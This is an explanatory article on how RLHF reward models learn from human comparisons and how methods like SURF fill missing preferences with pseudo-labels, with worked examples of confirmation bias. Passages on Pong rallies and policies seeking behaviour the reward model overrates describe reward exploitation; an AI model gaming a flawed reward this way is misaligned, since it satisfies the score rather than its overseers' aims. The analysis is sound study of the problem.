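# Filling in Missing Human Preferences with a Partly Trained Reward Model

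## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and where answers go missing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an agent or a language model on people's judgements of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns each action into a number, and the agent learns by trial and error to get the highest total it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A formula based on the robot's sensor readings would capture the aim only approximately, and the robot would often score well without doing what the designer wanted. However, a person who can't write the formula can usually tell which of two attempts went better. The method therefore collects such comparisons, fits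 a second model to them, called the reward model, and uses its scores in place of the formula.

Collections of comparisons always have gaps. People never see most pairs of attempts, and when they do see a pair, they sometimes decline to judge it or call it a tie. One way to fill a gap is to have the reward model predict the missing answer and then train it on that prediction. Whether this helps depends on how the reward model learns and why the answer is missing.

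### The training loop

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently proposed learning behaviour from preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent under training, or policy, plays a video game or controls a simulated robot, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward model. In the second, an annotator sees pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. In the third, a fitting procedure adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree as closely as possible with the answers so far. The policy then trains on the revised scores, and clips of its new behaviour form the next pairs.

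Annotators needed three to five seconds for a typical pair. In simulated robotics, with 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward. On Atari games, with 5,500 answers, the results ranged from better than training on the true reward to clearly worse.

Language models are trained in the same loop, except that the policy is the language model and the annotator compares two responses to one prompt. These comparisons cost far more. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 small. Lambert also points out that the winning response need not be correct, only better than the other one.

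### From an answer to a score

The link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write R(A) for the score that the reward model gives to segment A, summed over the steps of the clip; for a text, R(A) is a single score for the whole response. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. The fitting procedure also needs a measure of how far a prediction missed, and for that it uses the cross-entropy loss:

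loss = −[ m(A) × ln P(A over B) + m(B) × ln P(B over A) ]

Here m(A) and m(B) are the two parts of the label. The part for the answer the annotator chose is 1, and the other is 0.

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69. The table shows the loss for each possible answer and how strongly one training step pushes on the score difference (the slope of the loss).

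| Annotator's answer | Label | Loss | Push on the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 0) | 0.37 | widens it, strength 0.31 |
| B is better | (0, 1) | 1.17 | narrows it, strength 0.69 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.77 | narrows it, strength 0.19 |
| Skip | none | none | none |

An unexpected answer changes the reward model's scores more than twice as much as an expected one. A tie moves the two scores closer together, and its loss is lowest, at ln 2 (about 0.693), when they are equal. Only a skip leaves the reward model unchanged.

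The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change any prediction. The reward model can therefore learn from comparisons which of two segments is better, but not whether either is good.

Annotators also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This assumption changes the probability of 0.69 to 0.67 and limits the loss from any single answer to about 3. It was reasonable, since Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that their annotators erred in 5% to 10% of cases.

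Even with that correction, the formula is an approximation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests it on 1.14 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Votes comparing two versions of the same model were more lopsided than the formula predicts, by a factor of about 1.37 relative to votes comparing unrelated models.

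### Why answers are missing

Answers are most often missing because no annotator ever sees the pair. In the fullest schedule that Ibarz and colleagues ran, the policy took 50 million steps, and the annotator (usually a program that read the true game score) compared 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips. Those clips cover less than 1% of the policy's experience. Dividing all 50 million steps into non-overlapping clips would give two million clips and about two trillion possible pairs, too many to label on any budget.

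We learn nothing about the annotator from a pair that nobody asked about, but we may learn something about the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues drew their pairs at random, but Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the three disagreed most. The models already agreed on the pairs left over, though they could still have been wrong about them.

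An annotator who skips a comparison has at least looked at it. Christiano and colleagues provided a "can't tell" button for clips that an annotator did not understand or found hard to evaluate. They told annotators to expect many such cases with a simulated pendulum that had drifted off the side of the screen. For text, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators skipped tasks they could not rate effectively. Its scale also had a "Neither response is valid" option for pairs so bad that naming a winner would be pointless. An empty record can therefore mean that the annotator could not see, did not understand, or rejected both options, and nobody can tell which once the pair is removed from the data.

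Whether annotators reject both answers depends on their standards, which change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that period. Visitors chose "both are bad" in 17.1% of these votes on average, and for the same pair of models the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so visitors had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. "Both are bad" votes give information about the absolute quality of the two answers, which a formula based on differences cannot represent.

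The most obvious cause of a tie is that the two options really are alike. In *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot skills, people judged around 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did name a winner, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the behaviours differed enough. *CLARIFY* (2025) describes the same pattern for pairs of segments. As the difference in true reward shrank, human labellers gave clear answers less often and their answers were less accurate. Games with rare rewards also produce many ties. Ibarz and colleagues observe that in Montezuma's Revenge, a high proportion of clip pairs contain no scoring event in either clip.

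For language models, the evidence is less consistent. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three Arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws, and found almost no connection between a draw and how close the two models' overall ratings were. In a sample of 3,000 votes that GPT-4.1 rated for difficulty and subjectivity, draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. That makes sense, since a strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), however, finds that draws are concentrated among pairs of models whose decisive votes split nearly evenly.

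The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Lee measures closeness by the head-to-head vote and Tang and colleagues measure it by overall rating. Tang and colleagues also sort every vote into win, loss or draw, which probably counts "both are bad" votes as draws. A recorded tie may therefore mean that the answers were equally good, that the question was easy, or that both answers failed.

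Statisticians call answers "missing not at random" when the reason they are missing is connected with what the answer would have been. Skips and ties fit this description, because close pairs end up without a winner more often than lopsided ones. The pairs with a winner are therefore easier on average, and a reward model's accuracy on them is likely to overstate its accuracy on the pairs without one.

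### What the training data keep

The usual treatment of these cases dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues left incomparable pairs out of their database and gave ties the (0.5, 0.5) label shown in the table. In a footnote on their simulated annotator, they remark that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. Ibarz and colleagues kept both rules a year later.

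Builders of text datasets, by contrast, have often removed the tie option. Lambert describes both a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. In the early work that used the eight-point scale, the developers still reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues offered no "equally good" option, to discourage neutral answers and make annotators look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and the team averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result, which still produced ties. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 round to zero, for example, so a pair counted as undecided even though two people out of three preferred the first response. The team excluded all pairs that rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, as too uncertain to train on. *HelpSteer3-Preference*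 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a successor with over 40,000 samples, released the zero-average pairs but again kept them out of reward-model training.

Forcing annotators to choose between two responses probably recovers some faint preferences, but it also adds noise that someone has to filter out afterwards. In the 2024 project, when annotators had separately given both responses the same helpfulness score, direct comparison still produced a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A tie button might have hidden some of these preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues against forcing a choice, because an unsure annotator who has to choose may give an answer that reflects no preference at all. The paper recommends an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and a record of how often annotators use it.

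The way ties are counted also affects the results. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, the factor is 1.37 in data without ties and falls to 1.19 when each tie counts as half a win.

### A guess in place of a gap

A predicted label is the reward model's prediction of the answer an annotator would have given, added to the training data as if an annotator had given it. Most papers call it a pseudo-label. Skipping a pair does not change the model's scores, but training on a predicted label does, possibly in the wrong direction.

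The guesses can be unreliable because the model making them is only partly trained. Ibarz and colleagues note that a reward model gives small random values before it has seen any answers, so a guess based on those values is no better than chance. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of a randomly acting policy and trained the reward model on comparisons before the policy began to learn from it, to reduce the risk that the policy would settle irreversibly into bad behaviour.

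Human answers are also least informative at this stage, so the reward model's guesses are least reliable when they are most needed. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark whose simulated annotators can skip a comparison or declare a tie. The paper explains that a policy acting at random produces neither varied nor coherent behaviour, so an annotator who compares two pieces of it can convey little.

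The problem continues after the first few hundred answers are in. The policy keeps changing and reaches behaviour that no annotator has compared, so a reward model can be well trained on the policy's earlier behaviour but nearly untrained on what it does now. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

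Ibarz and colleagues tried early on to train a reward model on unlabelled moments of play as well as labelled ones, an approach called semi-supervised learning. It did little to reduce the number of human answers they needed, and it made training less stable. They could not tell whether the problem came from the images of Atari games or from reward learning itself.

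## Replacing the missing answer with the model's own prediction

Ibarz and colleagues (2018) gained little from unlabelled play, but a similar idea later worked in simulated robotics. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained a reward model on its own predictions as well as the annotator's answers, and the simulated robots performed better with the same number of answers. Many later papers use SURF as the baseline to improve on.

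The general technique, self-training, is much older. In 1965 Scudder analysed pattern-recognition machines that learn from their own decisions when no teacher supplies the correct ones. Dong-Hyun Lee applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2013, in the paper that gave pseudo-labels their name.

### One training step

SURF changes only how the reward model learns. Everything else comes from PEBBLE, a 2021 method in which the policy first explores widely without a reward model and then learns from one. PEBBLE stores the policy's past experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. Any two segments from this store make an unanswered pair, so unanswered pairs require no extra data collection. SURF draws ten of them at random for every pair the annotator answers, or a hundred if the total budget is below 1,000 answers.

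Each training step of the reward model then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of answered pairs and four times as many unanswered pairs.
2. For each unanswered pair, compute the probability that each segment wins, and take the likelier winner as the predicted label.
3. Ignore the prediction unless that probability exceeds a confidence threshold, which is 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task.
4. Cut a slightly shorter piece out of every segment, and let each pair keep its label.
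5. Compute the loss on the shortened pairs and adjust the reward model to reduce it.

The next step uses the adjusted model, so a pair that fell below the threshold may pass it later, and the predicted winner of a pair may change.

The loss in the last step has one part for each kind of pair:

total loss = L(A, B, m) + λ × k × L(C, D, m̂)

L is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, and each part is an average over the batch. A and B are an answered pair, and m is the annotator's label for it. C and D are an unanswered pair, and m̂ is the predicted label: (1, 0) if P(C over D) is above 0.5, and (0, 1) otherwise. The switch k equals 1 if the predicted winner's probability exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise, so a rejected prediction has the same effect as a skip. λ is the weight of predicted labels relative to the annotator's answers, and Park and colleagues set it to 1.

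The thresholds are easier to pass than they look. A probability of 0.99 requires a score difference of 4.6 between the two segments, and 0.999 requires 6.9. SURF's reward model scores each time step between −1 and 1, and a full segment has 60 steps, so an average gap of 0.08 per step passes the lower threshold and 0.12 passes the higher one.

SURF fills in preferences only for pairs that nobody was asked to compare. Its simulated annotator never skips a pair, and its predicted labels always have a winner. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method would predict preferences for pairs that a person had declined to judge or had called a tie.

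In SURF, the same model predicts the missing labels and is trained on them at every step. *PerSPL* (2026) separates these roles. It trains a reward model on human answers alone and uses it to label the unanswered pairs. It then restarts the reward model from random weights and trains it on the human and predicted labels, keeping the predicted ones fixed until the round ends. The retrained model relabels the unanswered pairs for the next round.

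### Hard and soft labels

SURF turns its predictions into hard labels. If the model gives the first option a 0.99 probability of being preferred, SURF records (1, 0), as if an annotator had chosen that option. A soft label would be (0.99, 0.01).

The table shows how the difference between the labels affects one training step. It uses the pair from the previous section, for which the reward model gives a probability of 0.69 that A wins, and assumes there is no threshold.

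| Label | Value | Push on the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hard predicted label | (1, 0) | widens it, strength 0.31 |
| Hard label, smoothed by 10% | (0.95, 0.05) | widens it, strength 0.26 |
| The model's own soft label | (0.69, 0.31) | none |

A model learns nothing from its own soft label on the same pair, because its prediction already matches the label. Soft labels can teach it something only if they come from elsewhere, such as another model, an earlier version, or a prediction on a different cut of the same segments. A hard label made from the model's own prediction always pushes it further towards the side it already favours. If the annotator would have chosen B, the push should have been 0.69 towards B.

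For a hard predicted label, the strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gives the predicted winner. A pair that passes a threshold of 0.99 therefore pushes with a strength below 0.01 before SURF cuts its segments. Cutting can make the model less certain, and the same label then pushes harder. Even small pushes can matter, because there are many unanswered pairs and the pushes from answered pairs also shrink as the model learns to predict them.

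Smoothing moves every hard label a fixed distance towards a tie. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried it in *RIME* on the answers of a simulated annotator that was wrong 30% of the time. Smoothing lowered performance slightly on three of the four tasks and raised it on the other. That isn't surprising, since it weakens right and wrong labels alike.

Some methods for language models also use thresholds to produce predicted labels, including those in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026).

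### Why a model can learn from its own guesses

A predicted label contains no new information about the annotator, but the unanswered segments may include behaviour that the answered pairs don't cover. Training on the label makes the reward model's predictions about that behaviour more confident.

Part of the benefit is sharper predictions. Park and colleagues describe their method as a form of entropy minimisation, which means pushing predictions away from even odds. This makes sense if most pairs have a clear winner, because a policy learns little from a reward model that scores everything about the same. It makes less sense in tasks where many pairs are true ties.

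Predicted labels also spread what the model has learned to similar pairs. Suppose an annotator has preferred upright walking robots to fallen ones. The reward model will then predict with high confidence that an upright segment C is preferred to a fallen segment D, though nobody has compared them. Training on that hard label raises the total score of C, and some of the increase may go to a long stride that appeared in none of the answered pairs. If long strides are part of good walking, the model has learned something true without another human answer, but if they only happened to occur in C, it has learned a mistake.

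SURF further constrains the model by cutting segments, which Park and colleagues call temporal cropping. For each pair, the program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a piece of that length from each 60-step segment, choosing the two starting points separately. The pieces must be equally long because the score is a sum over steps. Cropping assumes that an annotator who prefers one clip to another would still prefer it if both were slightly shifted or shortened. A single answer then covers 1,441 slightly different pairs. For unanswered pairs, SURF predicts the winner from the full segments and computes the loss on the pieces, so the model has to predict the same winner for altered copies of a pair.

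Cropping could cut out the moment that decided the comparison, and then the label would no longer fit. Park and colleagues tested this by varying how much the length could change. The widest range did slightly worse than the next widest, but every range did better than no cropping.

### The first results

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six simulated robot-arm tasks and three simulated walking or running tasks. The simulated annotator always answered according to the true reward, and each result is an average over five runs. SURF did better on all nine, and on four of the arm tasks it matched an agent trained directly on the true reward.

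One of those four was Window Open, where SURF needed 400 answers and about 40,000 unanswered pairs. PEBBLE needed 2,500 answers to do as well, roughly six times as many. However, the 2,500 figure comes from the original PEBBLE paper, and Park and colleagues did not rerun the experiment.

The Walker experiments also varied the budget from 50 to 400 answers. SURF helped at every size, most at 50 and 100. This is a little surprising, because a reward model trained on so few answers should make its worst guesses. But PEBBLE also has the most room for improvement there, and an annotator who is never wrong gives the model no errors to copy.

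SURF adds both predicted labels and cropping, so the gains could have come from cropping alone. To check, Park and colleagues added each change to PEBBLE separately on Walker, Window Open and a hammering task. Each change helped on its own, and the combination did best. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the predicted labels were useful.

The tests of the settings are narrower, since all of them used Walker with 100 answers:

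- Among thresholds of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999, only 0.95 clearly lowered performance. Image classifiers commonly use 0.95, but Park and colleagues suggest that a choice between only two options calls for a higher bar.
- Among ratios of one, two, four and seven unanswered pairs per answered pair, seven did slightly worse. They suspect that the reward model overfitted to the unanswered pairs.
- The weight λ mattered more than either. They tried values from 0.1 to 2 and concluded that further tuning would improve on their choice of 1.

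When the robots received camera images instead of exact positions, SURF used a lower λ of 0.1 on two of the three tasks and only one unanswered pair per answered pair. It still beat PEBBLE, but these settings don't seem to carry over from one kind of input to another.

### Later tests with a perfect annotator

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple reran both methods with ten runs per condition and an annotator that made no mistakes. In their results, a score of 1 means the policy did as well, averaged over training, as one trained on the true reward.

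| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.55 |

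SURF scored higher than PEBBLE in nine of ten conditions, although several of the leads are small compared with the variation between runs. The exception is Cheetah with 500 answers. The tenfold increase to 500 raised PEBBLE's score from 0.35 to 0.86, while SURF's stayed the same. Predicted labels may have limited the reward model once it had enough real ones, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of cropping.

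In the same study, Metcalf and colleagues made better use of unlabelled experience by training part of the reward model to predict what happens after each action. This requires only the recorded experience, so they didn't have to guess any answers. The better of their two versions averaged 0.64.

Choosing better questions for the annotator may also help more than predicting the missing answers. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps SURF's cropping but drops the predicted labels, and asks the annotator only about the policy's recent behaviour. This method beat SURF on all six locomotion tasks. However, it also takes many cropped pieces from each answered pair instead of one, and changes which experience the policy learns from, so the result doesn't show that dropping the predicted labels helped.

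Other researchers have found that SURF's advantage is uneven. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that SURF's published success rate on Sweep Into, about 75%, is close to PEBBLE's. *PARL* (2023) reports that SURF's performance varies with the quality and amount of the unlabelled data.

### Tests with wrong or human answers

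SURF does much worse when the annotator makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested it with five error rates of up to 30%, ten runs each, and it scored lower than PEBBLE on all six tasks. On Walker, where the maximum is 1,000, SURF averaged 211 and PEBBLE 692. On Hammer, SURF succeeded 11% of the time and PEBBLE 26%.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same on locomotion tasks. With random errors in 10% to 40% of answers, SURF scored below PEBBLE on all three tasks at every error rate. When the errors depended on what the segments look like, SURF was often the worst of the four methods on Cheetah. They suggest that SURF amplifies the annotator's mistakes by adding labels from a reward model that has already learned those mistakes.

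Their arm tasks are the same three that Cheng and colleagues used, but the results are in the opposite direction. With random errors in 10% to 30% of answers, SURF had a higher average than PEBBLE in eight of nine comparisons. This is weak evidence, because the five runs in each condition varied enormously. On Sweep Into with 10% errors, SURF averaged 1,432 with a standard deviation of 1,452. The evidence that annotator errors hurt SURF is therefore strong for locomotion but inconclusive for the robot arm.

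The results above all rely on simulated annotators. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead used 100 human comparisons for its locomotion tasks. Its policy learned only from recorded behaviour, so a learned simulator generated the extra segments. *LEASE* accepted a predicted label only if the reward model was confident and three copies of it roughly agreed. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the average score over six datasets rose from 59.4 to 64.4 with one learning algorithm and from 65.2 to 66.4 with another.

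The larger gain is fragile because about 3.5 of the 5 points come from a single dataset, on which the three runs differed widely. With the second algorithm, a reward model trained on 2,000 human comparisons reached 77.9, so the guesses recovered only a small part of the gain from 1,900 more human answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried accepting every predicted label. On one dataset of a hopping robot, this scored 54.4 with one algorithm and 53.5 with the other, compared with 55.8 and 56.7 without predicted labels. The drops are small, but the predicted labels were supposed to add information.

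How often the guesses are right depends heavily on the task. On three tasks for a simulated hand, Liu and colleagues found that 84% to 87% of the unscreened labels matched the true reward. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also generates labels from a small number of answered pairs. Excluding ties, it reports 98.8% accuracy on one walking dataset but only 67% on Sweep Into.

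## How a wrong prediction reinforces itself

Some predicted labels are wrong even on easy tasks. When a reward model trains on its own wrong label, it becomes more confident in the mistake and will probably give the pair the same label next time. Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias. The error then spreads from that pair to similar pairs and to the policy's behaviour.

### The push on a single pair

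Write d for the score difference R(A) − R(B), p for the predicted probability that A wins, and m for A's part of the label. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to p is −m/p + (1 − m)/(1 − p), and p itself changes with d at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

slope of the loss with respect to d = p − m

Training moves the score difference d against the slope, so a step of size 1 adds m − p to d. This push is zero for the model's own soft label, where m equals p. It also averages zero if a program draws the label at random, choosing A with probability p, because the push is then 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p. A hard label always matches the side that the model already favours, so its pushes do not average zero.

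Suppose the annotator would prefer A, but the score difference is −0.4, so the model gives A a 40% chance. The hard label is therefore "B". The table shows five steps of size 1 on that label.

| Steps on the label "B" | Score difference | Probability of A | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | −0.80 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | −1.11 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | −1.36 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | −1.56 | 17% | 83% |
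| 5 | −1.74 | 15% | 85% |

The model's confidence in its error has risen from 60% to 85% with no new evidence about the annotator.

The annotator now sees the pair and answers "A". One step on that answer adds 0.85 to the score difference, which reverses almost two thirds of the earlier shift and brings the probability of A back to 29%. But this is still below 50%, so the next predicted label is "B" again, and four more steps on that label lower the probability to 14%. If the annotator had answered before the first step, the probability of A would have risen to 55%, and every later hard label would have been "A". The same answer can therefore correct the model or have almost no lasting effect, depending on when the annotator gives it.

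A human answer that stays in the training data keeps raising p, the probability the model gives to the human's choice, A. Each step on the wrong label lowers p. If the model takes w steps on the wrong label for every step on the human answer, the two effects cancel when 1 − p = w × p, so p = 1 / (1 + w). With four wrong steps to each right one, p stays at about 20% however long training continues. A program has no reason to predict a label for a pair that someone has answered, but wrong labels on nearly identical pairs have much the same effect.

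Once the model is confidently wrong, though, a training step on a human answer changes it much more than a step on its own label. It would take about a hundred steps on the label "B" to raise the model's confidence in B from 60% to 99%, because each step has less effect as confidence grows. Six human answers of "A" in a row would then be enough to bring A back above 50%.

SURF's threshold of 0.99 would have rejected this pair at both 60% and 85%. The example describes training without a threshold, or a pair that has already passed one because of what the model learned from other data.

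The zero average for randomly drawn labels also holds for whole texts. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) uses this to explain why a language model grows overconfident when it trains on its own answers. In the study, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its answers, and repeated the cycle five times. Its uncertainty about its own answers fell by 60% over four rounds. The usual procedure departs from random drawing by leaving out unlikely words when it samples an answer and by training on each answer twice. When the researchers removed both departures, the uncertainty stayed flat, although they ran that version only once.

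Under the usual procedure, accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it fell from 86.7% to 80% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident. SURF's labelling rule is further from random drawing than this procedure is, because it always picks the more likely winner and can return to the same pair many times.

### Similar pairs

A reward model doesn't store a separate score for each segment. It computes all scores from the same parameters, so a step on one pair changes the scores of others. The effect is easiest to calculate when the score is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or stride length. Let x be the difference between the features of A and B, scaled to length 1, and let z be the difference between the features of C and D. A step on the first pair then changes the score difference of the second by

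(m − p) × (x · z)

where x · z, the dot product, measures how far the two differences point the same way. For a neural network, the same formula holds approximately for small steps, with the slopes of the scores in place of the features.

Suppose a second pair has an overlap of 0.8 with the first, and the model labels it correctly. Its score difference is 0.5, so the model gives C, the annotator's choice, a 62% chance. The five steps in the table lowered the first pair's score difference by 1.34, so they lower the second pair's by 0.8 times as much, or 1.07. C's chance drops to 36%. The model would now label both pairs wrongly, and training on either wrong label would strengthen the other.

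Correct labels spread in the same way. Suppose the wrong pair has three such neighbours, all still at 62% and labelled correctly. In one step on all four pairs, the wrong label lowers the first pair's score difference by 0.40 and the neighbours' labels raise it by 0.91. This takes A from 40% to 53%, so the predicted label is now correct. Whether an error grows or disappears depends heavily on the labels of neighbouring pairs.

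Soft labels can also spread false ties. In *STRAPPER*, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) imagine two driving clips that are nearly identical, except that in one the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. A labelling model early in training is likely to call them a tie. The student model learns from that soft label to score the clips alike, and then becomes the labelling model for the next round. If the student had already learned from other pairs to give the safe clip a 73% chance, a 50% label would pull it back with strength 0.23, the difference between the two. Kang and colleagues say that such pairs "get poorer" as training goes on. Their argument rests on an example, but it agrees with the formula.

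### Behaviour that the policy seeks out

The policy adds a second feedback loop because it trains on the reward model's scores and also produces the segments that the reward model labels. The methods of Park et al. and Liu et al. both have this loop.

Suppose the reward model scores long strides too high. The policy learns to take longer strides because they earn more reward. More of the unanswered pairs then contain long strides, and the model labels those segments as preferred. Training on these labels raises the score of long strides again, and the policy lengthens them further. A random sample of behaviour would contain both overrated and underrated segments, but a policy trained to maximise the score produces more of the overrated ones.

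An error can also last when the model scores a good behaviour too low. The policy stops producing that behaviour, so new pairs contain it less often and the annotator has fewer chances to correct the score.

Liu and colleagues define a coefficient for how badly reward errors carry over to a new policy:

C = | average reward error on the policy's behaviour ÷ average reward error on the recorded behaviour |

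If the reward model is off by 0.1 on average on the recorded behaviour and by 0.5 on what the policy now does, then C, the ratio of the two errors, is 5. The guarantee for the policy includes a reward-error term proportional to 1 + C, so the guarantee weakens as the policy moves into behaviour that the model scores inaccurately. C can understate the problem because overrated and underrated behaviour cancel out in the averages.

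Fresh human answers can break this loop if the annotator sees the new behaviour. But SURF, like Christiano and colleagues, shows the annotator pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, so the annotator is unlikely to see a mistake that all the copies share.

Some methods for language models have only the first loop. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), the reward model labels a fixed collection of response pairs in each round, using hard labels and a confidence threshold, as SURF does. Its errors can spread across the collection, but no policy adds new responses that exploit them.

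### Evidence from image classification

The clearest measurements of confirmation bias come from image classifiers. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. People had labelled a few of the training images, and the network labelled the rest, updating its labels after each pass through the data. The plain version of this method misclassified 11.4% of the validation images with 4,000 human labels and 52.4% with 500.

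A network trained on the 500 human labels alone had an error rate of 43.6%, which suggests that the predicted labels increased the error rate. The comparison is rough, because that network also had extra protection against overfitting and was tested on a different set of images. With 4,000 human labels, the error rate in the same comparison was much lower with predicted labels (11.4%) than without them (19.3%).

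Arazo and colleagues also found that the network became sharply more certain during training about the images it got wrong. They used soft labels, but their loss also penalised uncertain predictions, which pushes a model towards the class it already favours, much as a hard label does.

With 500 human labels, an average batch of 100 images contained only one that a person had labelled. Including at least 16 labelled images in each batch cut the error rate from 52.4% to 35.1%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, cut it to 32.1% on its own, and the two changes together cut it to 13.7%. With mixup, however, the error rate was higher with 64 human labels per batch (19.4%) than with eight (13.1%). SURF is better placed than the plain version because it uses one answered pair for every four unanswered ones.

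Accuracy can drop suddenly when human labels become scarce. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) tested a stronger method, FlexMatch, on an artificial problem with two interlocking crescents of points. By the end of training, the predicted labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 human labels per class, but much less accurate with 2.

Most of the damage happened early. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the method corrected its wrong labels only slightly. Wen and colleagues then supplied better labels from a clustering program for a short period, starting at different points in training. The better labels helped most at the very beginning, as in the example above, where a human answer before the first step would have changed the outcome.

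Reward models may not have the same sharp limit, since SURF with an error-free annotator helped most on Walker at the smallest labeling budgets.

### Measurements in reward models

Liu and colleagues tested the reward model directly as well as the policy. They compared its scores with the true reward on 500 data points unseen in training, for two recorded datasets of running and hopping robots. The model trained on every predicted label, without screening, was clearly less accurate than the one trained on 100 human comparisons alone. Its scores also covered a narrow range. This is a little surprising, since hard labels push scores apart, but contradictory labels on similar segments may have cancelled out.

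The less accurate reward model did not always produce a worse policy. On the same two datasets, unscreened labels lowered the policy's score with one learning algorithm (from 56.0 to 53.9 and from 59.1 to 54.5) but raised it slightly with the other (from 53.6 to 55.0 and from 48.3 to 49.9).

Liu and colleagues also found that the reward model predicted held-out answers more accurately when it was trained on more human comparisons. Yet the full method, with screening, performed only slightly worse when they cut the comparisons from 100 to 20. The average policy score fell from 64.4 to 63.6 on the locomotion tasks and from 71.3 to 68.6 on the simulated hand. They attribute the small drop to the simple rewards in these tasks.

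*PerSPL* measures this effect for language, in reward models that predict individual users' preferences. It labels each response as one a user would or would not prefer by comparing scores across different prompts. Human comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. If the two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the two responses to another score 1 and 0, the model ranks both pairs correctly but scores the loser of the first pair far above the winner of the second. Labels based on these scores can then be wrong in the same direction for every response to a prompt.

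Adding predicted labels to such a model lowered its accuracy in all four test settings, by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points for users in the training data. With a small penalty that keeps the average score of each human-labelled pair near zero, the predicted labels instead raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The penalty made almost no difference without predicted labels, so the poorly aligned scores lowered accuracy through self-training.

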